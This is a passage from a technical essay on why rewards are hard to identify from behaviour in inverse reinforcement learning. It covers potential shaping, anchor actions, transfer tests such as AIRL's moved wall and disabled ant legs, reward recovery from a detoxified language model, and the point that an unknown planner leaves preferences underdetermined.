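The apparent randomness has two common explanations. In Rust's model, Zurcher's choices look random only because he responds to things the statistician cannot see, such as a driver's report that a bus is running smoothly or a workshop with no free bays. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that estimates rewards from behaviour, often assume instead that the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts predict the same choices from the same reward when their scales match, so a record of states and choices cannot show which is right. The record can still provide evidence against an assumption they share. Rust's model required the unseen factors to be independent from month to month, and he found strong evidence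 that, for the newer buses, they were not.

### A reward that fits any policy

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose an observer who knows the policy declares that log π(a|s) is the agent's reward. If every situation has value zero, the future contributes nothing, and the value of each action is just log π(a|s). Exponentiating these action values gives the policy's probabilities, which sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Zero values therefore satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution. Applying the softmax formula to the action values then returns exactly the original policy.

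This works for any policy that gives every action some probability, including one that somebody made up at random. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the estimated reward is the true one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the trivial estimator and show how it differs from the true reward r:

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s')] − V(s)

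The estimated reward mixes what the agent gets now with what it expects to get later, so an unpleasant action that leads to a good outcome will look rewarding in itself.

An observer who relies on the log-policy reward will also expect the agent to keep making the same choices when the consequences of its actions change, as if it acted purely from habit. This is because the reward gives every situation a value of zero, wherever the actions lead.

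### Why shaping leaves choices unchanged

The log-policy reward is one member of a large family. Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and define a new reward

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s')] − h(s)

AI researchers call this potential shaping, after work by Ng and colleagues in 1999. Choosing h = V gives the log-policy reward. When the agent acts in situation s, the change subtracts h(s) from its reward and adds the discounted value of h for the next situation. When the agent acts in that next situation, the same discounted amount is subtracted, so the two cancel and only the subtraction of h(s) remains. Because h(s) is the same for every action, it gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another.

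The equations show the same thing. Try V(s) − h(s) as the new value of each situation. The new value of an action is then

r(s,a) + β E[h(s')] − h(s) + β E[V(s') − h(s')]

The two terms in h(s') cancel, leaving r(s,a) + β E[V(s')] − h(s), or Q(s,a) − h(s). The value of every action in s therefore falls by h(s), so the smoothed maximum also falls by h(s), from V(s) to V(s) − h(s). This confirms the trial value. In the softmax formula, subtracting h(s) from the value of every action multiplies the top and bottom by exp(−h(s)), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same in every situation.

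Rewards related in this way are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same behaviour in the environment where the observer watches the agent. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that, if the observer knows the discount factor and where actions lead, any two rewards that give the same softmax choices differ only by potential shaping. More rewards fit the same choices if the observer does not know the discount factor, as Zurcher's case shows, or does not know the agent's planner.

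### Two agents at a pair of levers

A small example shows what this ambiguity can hide. An agent faces two levers. The left lever leads to room L and the right lever to room R. Each room has a single action, an exit that ends the task. The discount factor is 0.5 and the softmax scale is 1. Two agents have these rewards:

| Action | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pull left | 1 | −1 |
| Pull right | 0 | 0 |
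| Exit room L | 0 | 4 |
| Exit room R | 0 | 0 |

Agent A likes pulling the left lever and does not care about the rooms. Agent B dislikes pulling it but wants what room L offers. The left lever is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 to A and −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 to B, and the right lever is worth 0 to both. Each agent therefore pulls left with probability exp(1)/(exp(1) + 1), or 73.1%. B's reward is A's reward after shaping, with h set to −4 for room L and 0 everywhere else.

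Every pull has the same probability under both rewards, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long the observer watches. Now suppose someone swaps the rooms, so that the left lever leads to R and the right lever to L, and tells the agents. Nothing changes for A, which still pulls left 73.1% of the time. For B, the left lever is now worth −1 and the right lever 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it pulls left only 4.7% of the time. A single pull to the left would now favour A by about 15 to 1.

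An observer using the log-policy reward predicts 73.1% after the swap, whichever agent they have been watching. This prediction is correct for A, but only because A has no preference about where the levers lead.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes potential shaping as preserving optimal behaviour in all environments, yet swapping the rooms changes B's behaviour but not A's. This apparent conflict comes from a difference in what the reward can depend on. In the original definition of potential shaping, the reward may depend on where an action actually leads, so the shaping term changes with the destination. Applied to A with the same h, this shaping subtracts 2 points from any pull that leads to room L and adds 4 for leaving it. After the swap, the right lever is worth −2 + 0.5 × 4 = 0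 and the left lever is still worth 1, so the agent continues to behave like A.

B's reward for pulling left is −1 wherever the lever leads. In the original layout the left lever always leads to room L, so this reward is indistinguishable from a penalty for going there. Rewards for transitions that cannot happen in the observed environment can take any value without affecting behaviour there, which Skalse and colleagues list as a separate source of ambiguity.

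### Fixing one action's reward in advance

The logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over another equals the difference between their Q values. If a situation has three actions, the choices give two independent differences, but there are three rewards to find, so one number remains undetermined in each situation.

Researchers usually supply the missing number by assuming the reward of one action in each situation, called the anchor action. They often set this reward to zero. Kang shows why this is enough to recover the other rewards when the discount factor and the consequences of actions are known. The anchor's reward and its observed probability determine the value of every situation. The odds then give the value of each remaining action, and subtracting the discounted future value leaves its reward.

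With the levers, each room has only one action, the exit, so that has to be the anchor. Suppose the researcher sets the rewards for both exits and the right lever to 0. Both rooms and the right lever are then worth 0. Odds of 73.1 to 26.9 mean that the left lever is worth 1 point more than the right. Since room L is worth 0, the reward for pulling left must be 1, and the researcher has recovered A's reward exactly.

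If the agent was B, the researcher has the wrong reward for the left lever and for the exit from room L. The researcher can't detect this from the fit, because the estimate reproduces the agent's policy perfectly. But after the swap, the researcher predicts that B will pull left 73.1% of the time, and B does so only 4.7% of the time. If the researcher had known that leaving room L was worth 4, the same calculation would have given B's actual reward for the left lever, 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.

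Kang treats this assumption as a normalization, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor can spoil forecasts even when the fit is perfect. Kang's description holds for preferences as they show up in the observed choices, since every observed policy has a matching reward with the anchors at zero. But the assumption rules out B, whose exits differ in value. Anyone who sets both exits to zero to forecast what happens after the rooms change is making a factual claim about the agent.

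Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) of people reading serialised fiction, in which the anchor is to stop reading. We can reasonably assume that someone who has given up on a story gets nothing more from it. In the bus garage, Kang treats replacing the engine as the anchor. Rust estimated the replacement cost but assumed it was the same at every mileage, which serves a similar purpose. If engines with higher mileage had fetched less as scrap, replacing them would have cost more, and that difference would have been absorbed into the model's estimate of running costs.

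Researchers can sometimes use data in place of an assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that it is enough to know the average reward in each situation under some stated mix of actions, without knowing the reward of any single action. In medicine, for example, separate records might show how patients in each condition fared on average under standard care. That average could determine the missing number, provided the recorded outcomes measure the same thing as the reward. Observing the agent in several sufficiently different environments can also help.

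### Forecasts that every equivalent reward shares

Econometricians reply that a researcher may not need the true reward. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) as showing that some forecasts about changed conditions are identified even when the reward is not. For those forecasts, every reward that explains the observed choices equally well gives the same answer.

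Suppose the rooms stay where they were, but pulling left now earns the agent 1 extra point. The left lever is then worth 1 + 1 = 2 to A and −1 + 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 to B, so both agents pull left 88.1% of the time. The log-policy reward gives the same prediction, because the extra point widens the left lever's lead over the right one from 1 to 2. More generally, adding the same bonus to the original reward and the shaped one leaves them differing by the same shaping terms, which still cancel as long as actions lead where they did before.

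Comparisons between policies can be safe in the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every equivalent reward, provided the consequences of actions and the discount factor do not change. With the original rooms, always pulling left beats always pulling right by 1 point for both A and B, so an adviser choosing between these policies would not need to know which agent was asking. After the swap, always pulling left is still better by 1 point for A but worse by 3 points for B.

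Raising the price of a bus engine works like an extra payment, because it adds a known cost to one action and does not change how engines wear. Once the researcher has chosen a discount factor and converted dollars into units of reward, all cost functions that fit the observed choices equally well give the same forecast of demand. Rust's two demand curves still differ because they assume different discount factors. When a price rise is permanent, a forward-looking manager considers the cost of the next engine as well as this one, while a myopic manager considers only this one.

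Forecasting the effect of a change in how far the buses run each month is riskier, though Rust includes it among the experiments his model makes possible. Such a change alters how quickly an engine accumulates mileage, so it changes the consequences of keeping the engine, much as swapping the rooms changes the consequences of pulling a lever. Two cost functions that give the same predictions for every past decision may give different predictions after this change. The accuracy of the forecast then depends on the assumptions Rust used to choose between them, such as a replacement cost that does not vary with mileage.

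### Matching the data to the question

Skalse and colleagues turn these cases into a general test. They treat a source of data as a function f that takes the agent's reward and returns what an observer would see with unlimited data. They treat a use of the reward as another function, g, which returns whatever the observer wants to work out. The data are sufficient for that use if, for any two rewards R1 and R2,

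f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2)

The condition means that if the data cannot distinguish two rewards, both must give the same result in the intended use. Let f give the agent's policy in the original rooms. If g gives the policy after a known payment, with everything else unchanged, the condition holds for all rewards related by shaping. If g gives the policy after the swap, A and B violate the condition.

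A better algorithm cannot tell A's reward from B's using only the policy in the original rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an object leaves the reward ambiguous, so does everything computed from that object alone. A and B have the same policy in those rooms, so anything computed from it is also the same for both. An algorithm that returns A's reward relies on a built-in assumption to choose it over B's, whether or not its designers stated it.

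A different kind of data may distinguish the two agents where more of the same kind would not. Skalse and colleagues also consider comparisons between trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. Asking the agents to compare "pull left, then leave room L" with "pull right, then leave room R" would not help, because the left-hand route scores 1 point more for both. But if the observer asks them to compare "start in room L, then leave it" with "start in room R, then leave it", and both answer truthfully, A will be indifferent and B will prefer room L by 4 points.

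## Learned rewards tested in changed environments

Behaviour in a second environment can also separate rival rewards. Some researchers test a reward learned in one environment by training a new artificial agent on it in another and scoring that agent with the true reward, which they know because they set it. Others narrow the set of possible rewards by watching the original agent in both environments and looking for a reward that explains its choices in each.

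### Learning a reward while imitating

The retraining tests in Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how far apart imitation and transfer can be. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy to imitate an expert and, in alternation, a classifier to tell the policy's actions from the expert's. The classifier's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert is

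D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the learner's current probability of taking action a in situation s, and f is a function that the classifier adjusts to fit the data. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).

Suppose the expert takes an action 80% of the time, f has reached log 0.8, and the learner takes the action only 20% of the time. Then D is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8, and the learner gets a reward of log 4, about 1.4, for taking the action, so it takes it more often. When the learner also reaches 80%, it matches the expert, D is 0.5, and the reward is zero.

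At that point f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. If f can depend freely on situations and actions, AIRL therefore ends up with the log-policy reward, which predicts that habits will persist when the rules change. Fu and colleagues avoid this by splitting f into parts:

f = g(s) + βh(s') − h(s)

The function g, which serves as the learned reward after training, depends only on the current situation. The terms in h have the form of potential shaping and account for the value of what comes later, so g does not have to include it. Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the situation, the outcome of each action is certain, and the environment meets a condition on how its situations connect.

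### A moved wall and two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues trained each expert policy on the true reward, then hid that reward from the methods under test. They first measured imitation in the original environments, using 50 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The table gives average scores on the true reward, where higher is better. GAIL is an earlier adversarial method that copies a policy without recovering a reward.

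| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward on situations and actions | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, reward on situations only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

The less restricted form of AIRL imitated better on all four tasks and scored about twice as high on Half-Cheetah. Anyone using these scores to choose between the two forms would have picked the one that failed the transfer tests.

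In one of those tests, the agent was a point that moved through a small maze to a target. During training, a wall forced it to go around on the left. For the test, Fu and colleagues moved the wall so the agent had to go around on the right, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. Only AIRL with the situation-only reward consistently produced policies that reached the target. Rewards that could depend on actions encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked.

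The other test changed the agent's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the learned situation-only reward, the ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, and scored 130.3. GAIL's copied policy scored −58.8, and none of the alternatives moved the ant forwards. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice the score with the learned reward. The gap could come from errors in the learned reward or from that reward being harder to train on.

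Fu and colleagues also tested an older adversarial method, GAN-GCL, which compares whole trajectories. It failed both transfer tests, but it had already imitated poorly on three of the four original tasks, so its failures are weak evidence about transfer.

The maze result rules out repeating the old path as the learned goal. The target stayed in the same place, so the result does not show whether the goal was to reach the target or to reach that spot in the maze. To tell these apart, researchers would have to move the target, as others later moved the coin in the game CoinRun.

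These tests are now about nine years old. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent benchmark in which AIRL received 200 demonstrations on each of four simulated bodies. Relative to a policy trained on the true reward, AIRL scored 92% on Hopper, 79% on Walker, 69% on Ant and slightly over 100% on Humanoid. GAIL scored close to AIRL on three of these and well above it on Ant, at 88%. The benchmark measures imitation in the original environments, so it is not evidence for or against the transfer results.

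Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL. It estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. This is good evidence that the estimated reward is useful for recommending routes, but much weaker evidence of how the same travellers would choose if everyone had an electric bicycle and hills no longer affected their choices.

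### What a situation-only reward assumes

The shaping term βE[h(s')] usually varies with the action. A reward that depends only on the current situation can include this term only if it is the same for every action. So if one action leads from a situation to x and another leads from it to y, h(x) must equal h(y). If chains of such pairs link all the situations, h must be constant, and the only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to the reward.

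In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what the actions must be like for this to work. If every situation offers only one action, with random results, all the situations may be linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its goals because it never makes a choice. Cao and colleagues prove that the linking condition is necessary and sufficient when each action's outcome is certain. When outcomes are random, the condition is still sufficient if each situation offers at least as many sufficiently different actions as there are situations that could follow it.

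The restriction helps only if the agent's reward really has this form. Suppose a commuter takes the bus to an office in the north of a city or the train to one in the south, and takes the bus on 73.1% of mornings. Let b be how much more she enjoys the bus ride than the train ride, and n how much more she enjoys a day in the northern office. With softmax choice and a discount factor of 0.9, the logarithm of her odds gives

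b + 0.9n = 1

A situation-only reward sets b to zero, so n must be 1.11. If the company swapped the destinations of the bus and the train, this reward would predict that she takes the bus on 26.9% of mornings. But if she likes the bus and does not care which office she works in, she would keep taking it on 73.1% of mornings, like the agent that cared only about its lever.

Observed choices can sometimes refute the assumption. If a tram also went to the northern office, a commuter with a situation-only reward would take it as often as the bus, since both lead to the same place. Cao and colleagues give the general test, a set of equations that has a solution only if some situation-only reward fits the policy. With just the bus and the train, a solution always exists, so the test cannot detect a taste for buses.

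### An observer who designs the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the observer can redesign the environment and watch the same agent again. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), earlier work with several environments aimed to mimic behaviour in those environments, not to generalise to new tasks.

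Amin and Singh first give the observer complete control over where actions lead. To compare situations x and y, the observer lets the agent in either one choose between staying and moving to the other. If the agent stays in x, x is worth at least as much as y. One environment can contain many such pairs, so seven rounds of elimination are enough to find the best of 100 situations, and seven more to find the worst.

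The observer then places every other situation on a scale from the worst to the best. In each one, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst situation with probability α and otherwise to the best. If the agent refuses the gamble when α is 0.5 but accepts it when α is 0.25, the situation's reward must lie between 50% and 75% of the way from worst to best. Seven rounds of halving narrow this interval to less than 1% of the scale, and each round can cover all the situations at once. The procedure takes about 21 environments, a number that grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the permitted error.

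Amin and Singh assume that the agent always takes an optimal action. Such an agent behaves the same whether it prefers one outcome to another by one point or by a hundred, so the procedure can't determine the reward's units or any constant added to it. They regard these differences as superficial and compare rewards after rescaling each to range from 0 to 1. A reward of zero everywhere is a harder problem, because it makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour in any number of environments. They exclude it by assuming that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

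Real observers seldom have such control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. If the agent passes through another square on its way to the 10-point square, it may value that square, or the square may just be on the shortest path. The observer can find out which by testing the agent in a maze where that square is nearby and the 10-point square is far away.

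In this simulation, the choice of mazes mattered as well as their number. The best of many single-maze methods had an error above 5 points on its worst square. After 25 mazes, each picked to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible, the error was 0.27. With randomly drawn mazes, the error was 0.97 at best and seemed to have stopped falling. Amin and Singh suggest that the random mazes had by then provided all the information that typical random mazes can.

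### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough, even if the reward depends on actions as well as situations. The agent must use softmax choice with a known scale and have the same reward in both environments. The observer must know the agent's exact policy, the discount factor and where actions lead in each. The environments must also differ in the right way. Let w and w̃ be functions that assign a number to each situation, and let tildes mark the second environment. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

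w(s) − βE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − β̃Ẽ[w̃(s')]

can hold for every situation and action only when at least one of w and w̃ is constant. Each side is a change that shaping could make to the reward without affecting behaviour in one environment. If the two sides can match with neither function constant, the same change may go undetected in both.

For a value-distinguishing pair, at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant. If none fits, one of the assumptions is false. For example, the agent's tastes may have changed between the two observations, or it may not have understood the new rules.

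| | Fu and colleagues | Amin and Singh | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments needed | One | Several, of the observer's design | Two that are value-distinguishing |
| What the reward may depend on | Situation | Situation | Situation and action |
| How the agent chooses | Softmax choice | Always a best action | Softmax choice with a known scale |
| What remains unknown | A constant | A constant and the units | A constant |

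For the commuter, swapping the destinations gives a second equation, in which the sign of n is reversed. If she then takes the bus on half of all mornings,

b − 0.9n = 0

Together the equations give b = 0.5 and n = 0.56, so she likes both the bus and the northern office. The observer no longer has to assume that either taste is zero.

However, the swap does not show whether she prefers being at home to being at work. Suppose her true reward includes an extra point for each morning at home. She is at home once a day whichever way she travels, so the point affects none of her choices. As long as she alternates between home and an office, rearranging the routes will not reveal it, and neither will changing how much she discounts the future. Cao and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which every move from one group of situations leads to a second group that the agent can enter only from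 the first. If the northern office closed and the bus brought her straight home again, her choices would help show her preference, because taking the bus would mean another morning at home in place of a day at work.

A change can also be too small to be useful. Suppose the bus goes to the southern office on 5% of days and the train runs as before. The logarithm of the commuter's odds changes by only 0.045n, so an error of less than 5% in her estimated odds is enough to shift the estimate of n by 1. Cao and colleagues note the same problem with their theorem, which guarantees a unique answer but not a stable one when the observer has limited data.

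They also ran a simulation with 10 situations, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. They learned rewards from one exactly known policy that reproduced its probabilities with errors on the order of one in ten thousand but clearly differed from the true reward. Adding a second policy, from an agent with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, let them recover the true reward up to a constant, with small numerical errors. This is a clean demonstration, but it varied the agent's patience (its discount factor) and not the transition rules. Outside a simulation, it would usually be easier to change the transition rules, for example by changing a route, than to change someone's patience.

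The environment that needs to change can include other agents. If rangers always patrol the north of a park and a poacher always goes south, the poacher may fear the rangers or may expect more animals in the south. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games an observer who sees only responses to one fixed strategy cannot learn enough to choose a good one, however long they watch. Their algorithm varies the strategy to get informative responses. The upper bound on its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions, which they show is close to the best possible rate. The algorithm assumes a softmax opponent whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learned reward only has to lead the rangers to a nearly optimal patrol, so it need not be the true reward.

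### Rewards written as code

A neural network that represents a reward is hard to inspect, so Sapora and colleagues have a language model write the reward as a short Python program. Their system, GRACE, starts with demonstrations and examples of other behaviour. It keeps the programs that best separate the two, then prompts the language model to revise them using the cases where they fail.

On 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds, the programs reached an accuracy of 1.0, meaning they scored every expert state above every negative one. This is evidence that a program can recognise the expert's successes among the examples supplied, but it may do so for the wrong reason. In a test on Android phones, the positive examples came from people using the Clock app and the negative ones from other apps, so a program that did little more than check whether the Clock was open could do well.

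A stronger test is to train new agents on the learned reward programs and measure the agents' true success. With eight demonstrations per task, these agents matched those trained on the true reward on most of the BabyAI tasks in Sapora and colleagues' main comparison. On one new task, opening a door that matches another, they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. The program for that task may have been wrong, or it may have been correct but given too little guidance along the way, which Sapora and colleagues found sometimes left agents stuck.

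The main experiments do not include a test like the ant's, in which the rules change after the reward is learned. Readable code would make such a test easier to design, because a researcher could look for a suspicious condition, such as the name of an app, and build a case in which that condition gives the wrong answer. But reading the code shows only what the learned reward is, not whether the demonstrator had the same goal.

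### Rewards recovered from language models

Developers often train language models with a reward that outsiders never see. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tested whether IRL could recover such a reward, using one they knew. They trained small language models (135 to 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier's scores as the reward. For each of many prompts, they took one completion from the original model and one from the trained model. They then fitted a reward that scored the trained model's completion higher.

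They compared two standard methods. The max-margin method requires the preferred completion to outscore the other by a set amount, and the max-entropy method models the choice between the two with a softmax. Their own "failure-aware" versions put extra weight on pairs that the fitted reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. Some versions identified these pairs from the fitted scores alone, and others also used true toxicity labels.

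The researchers measured how well a fitted reward matched the true one using a distance called STARC. In this one-step setting, STARC subtracts the average from each set of scores, divides each set by the total size of its deviations, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets. Suppose the true scores for three texts are 3, 2 and 1. Fitted scores of 30, 20 and 10 are at distance 0, because only the units differ. Fitted scores of 10, 1 and 0 put the texts in the right order but are at distance 0.42, because the gaps between them are in the wrong proportion. In tasks with several steps, researchers would also have to decide whether to ignore differences due to shaping.

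The table gives the results for the 410-million-parameter model. Higher F1 and AUC scores mean that the fitted reward classifies completions better. For STARC, lower scores are better.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Max-entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware max-margin, true labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware max-entropy, true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
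| Failure-aware max-margin, fitted scores | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware max-entropy, fitted scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The two versions with the best F1 scores are the furthest from the true reward. In the paper's table, the versions that used true labels have the smallest STARC distances, although the text reports the smallest distance for the version that works without labels. An outsider trying to discover a hidden reward would not have true labels.

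Patel and colleagues prove that adding constraints from failures leaves fewer rewards that satisfy all the constraints, and conclude that the distance to the true reward cannot increase. That conclusion holds only if the true reward satisfies the added constraints. In some pairs, the trained model's completion was presumably the more toxic one. The true reward gets such a pair "wrong", so a method that requires rewards to get it "right" may exclude the true reward. This could explain the large distances in the last two rows, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

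Retraining gave better results. When Patel and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on the recovered rewards, the failure-aware reward reduced toxic output to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. The recovered reward is useful for making this kind of model less toxic on this kind of prompt.

Even a STARC distance of zero would show only that the method had recovered the classifier's scores. The trained model might have learned to avoid toxic language or to avoid whatever the classifier flags, and on most prompts both goals would lead to the same behavior. They could lead to different behavior on prompts where the classifier is known to make mistakes, such as harmless sentences that it marks as toxic.

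## Agents whose rationality is unknown

Cao and colleagues could recover a reward from two environments because they assumed that the observer knows the agent's planner, which is how the agent turns rewards into choices. Observers of real people have to guess the planner, and in the gems puzzle a wrong guess was enough to make a model pick the wrong gem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that if an observer assumes nothing about the planner, even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour does not rule out any reward.

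### Three explanations of one walk

Armstrong and Mindermann write a person's policy as π = p(R), where R is the reward and p is the planner, including its biases. The observer sees only π, so every pair (p, R) that produces π fits the evidence.

Suppose the woman at the fork goes left to the bakery every morning. Then the bakery and the pharmacy swap buildings, and she goes right. At least three pairings of a goal with a way of acting on it fit her behavior.

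| Planner | Reward for bakery | Reward for pharmacy | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Left | Right |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Left | Right |
| Indifferent: heads for the bakery whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Left | Right |

The swap rules out a simple liking for left turns, but no further change to the street will distinguish these three pairs. Reversing both the planner and the reward cancels out, like two minus signs, so the first two pairs predict the same behavior in every environment. The indifferent planner matches them because it lists everything she does in each situation. If she does something unexpected, the observer can add it to the list.

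For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is simple, because a planner can output the same policy whatever reward it receives. The policy alone therefore does not determine the reward when the planner is unknown. Amin and Singh avoid this problem with specially designed environments only because they assume that the agent always acts optimally.

All three pairs predict the woman's walks perfectly, but they have different implications for someone who wants to help her. If the first is right, a driver should take her to the bakery; if the second is right, to the pharmacy; if the third is right, it makes no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the stakes by regret, the best result available under her true reward minus the result she gets. If one shop is worth 1 to her and the other −1, taking her to the wrong one causes a regret of 2. A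 driver who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever shop she prefers, and an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that no strategy can guarantee less than half the worst possible regret.

### What the simplicity result proves

Nobody would seriously propose that the woman hates the bakery and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. Yet Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help rule out such proposals. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

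They compare every compatible pair with the policy itself. Anyone who has such a pair can get the policy with a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra symbols are also enough to turn the policy into a compatible pair, by combining a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the policy. Another simple pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This reward is closely related to the log-policy reward.

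Suppose the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long and each conversion adds at most 50. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,950 bits, and the indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,050. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds only a few bits, so any pair and its opposite have nearly the same complexity.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which these conversions add at most a small constant c. Without that assumption the result can fail, because someone could invent a language that encodes the true pair as a single character and makes all the others extremely long. The proof also assumes that the observer fully knows the policy and the environment, so the result does not depend on a shortage of data.

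The result establishes that the degenerate pairs come within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, and that a pair and its opposite are within c bits of each other. A gap of a few bits can still matter. If the observer's prior probability for a pair halves with each extra bit, a ten-bit gap gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the simpler pair. But the result doesn't determine which of two opposite pairs is shorter, and that could depend on something as irrelevant as whether the language's command for finding a maximum is shorter than its command for finding a minimum.

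Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the degenerate pairs, and they support this with informal arguments. One is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from mistakes.

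These arguments show that a sensible account is complicated, but the conjecture needs it to be more complicated than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, which must itself be very long. If the brain contains something like goals and a planning process, the shortest program might simulate both, and a sensible account could then be about as simple as any other. The best argument for the conjecture is that a sensible account includes a judgement of how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, which a program that only reproduces the choices does not need. The conjecture may well be true, but it is much less secure than the theorems.

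Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains even if the measure also counts a program's running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has a very simple planner or a very simple reward.

### Mistakes about what people know and plan

An observer who assumes a plausible planner can still infer the wrong goals by getting a detail wrong. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. And in a record of keystrokes, a person who keeps forgetting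 passwords may appear to intend to reset them over and over.

Biases about time cause similar errors. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. She loses 1 point for doing the work, whichever day she does it, and a little more for each day she delays. Finishing earns her an unknown reward. A fully rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or never, but the simulated Alice puts it off until the last possible day.

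One model assumes that Alice is rational apart from softmax noise. After she has put off writing the paper for six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she then writes it, the model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of the reward returns to about where it began. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t days away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). People who discount like this can plan to work tomorrow and then change their minds when tomorrow comes. This model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

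Even if we know that a person discounts hyperbolically, we still don't know which planner they use. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person who can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home (0). Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

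A resolute person joins the gym and exercises even when tempted to go home. A naive person joins but then goes home without exercising, and a sophisticated person foresees that they would do the same, so never joins. All three have the same reward and discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents who discount in this way, an observer generally cannot learn enough about the reward from behaviour to identify the right optimal policy, however much behaviour they see.

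### When the better forecast has the worse goal

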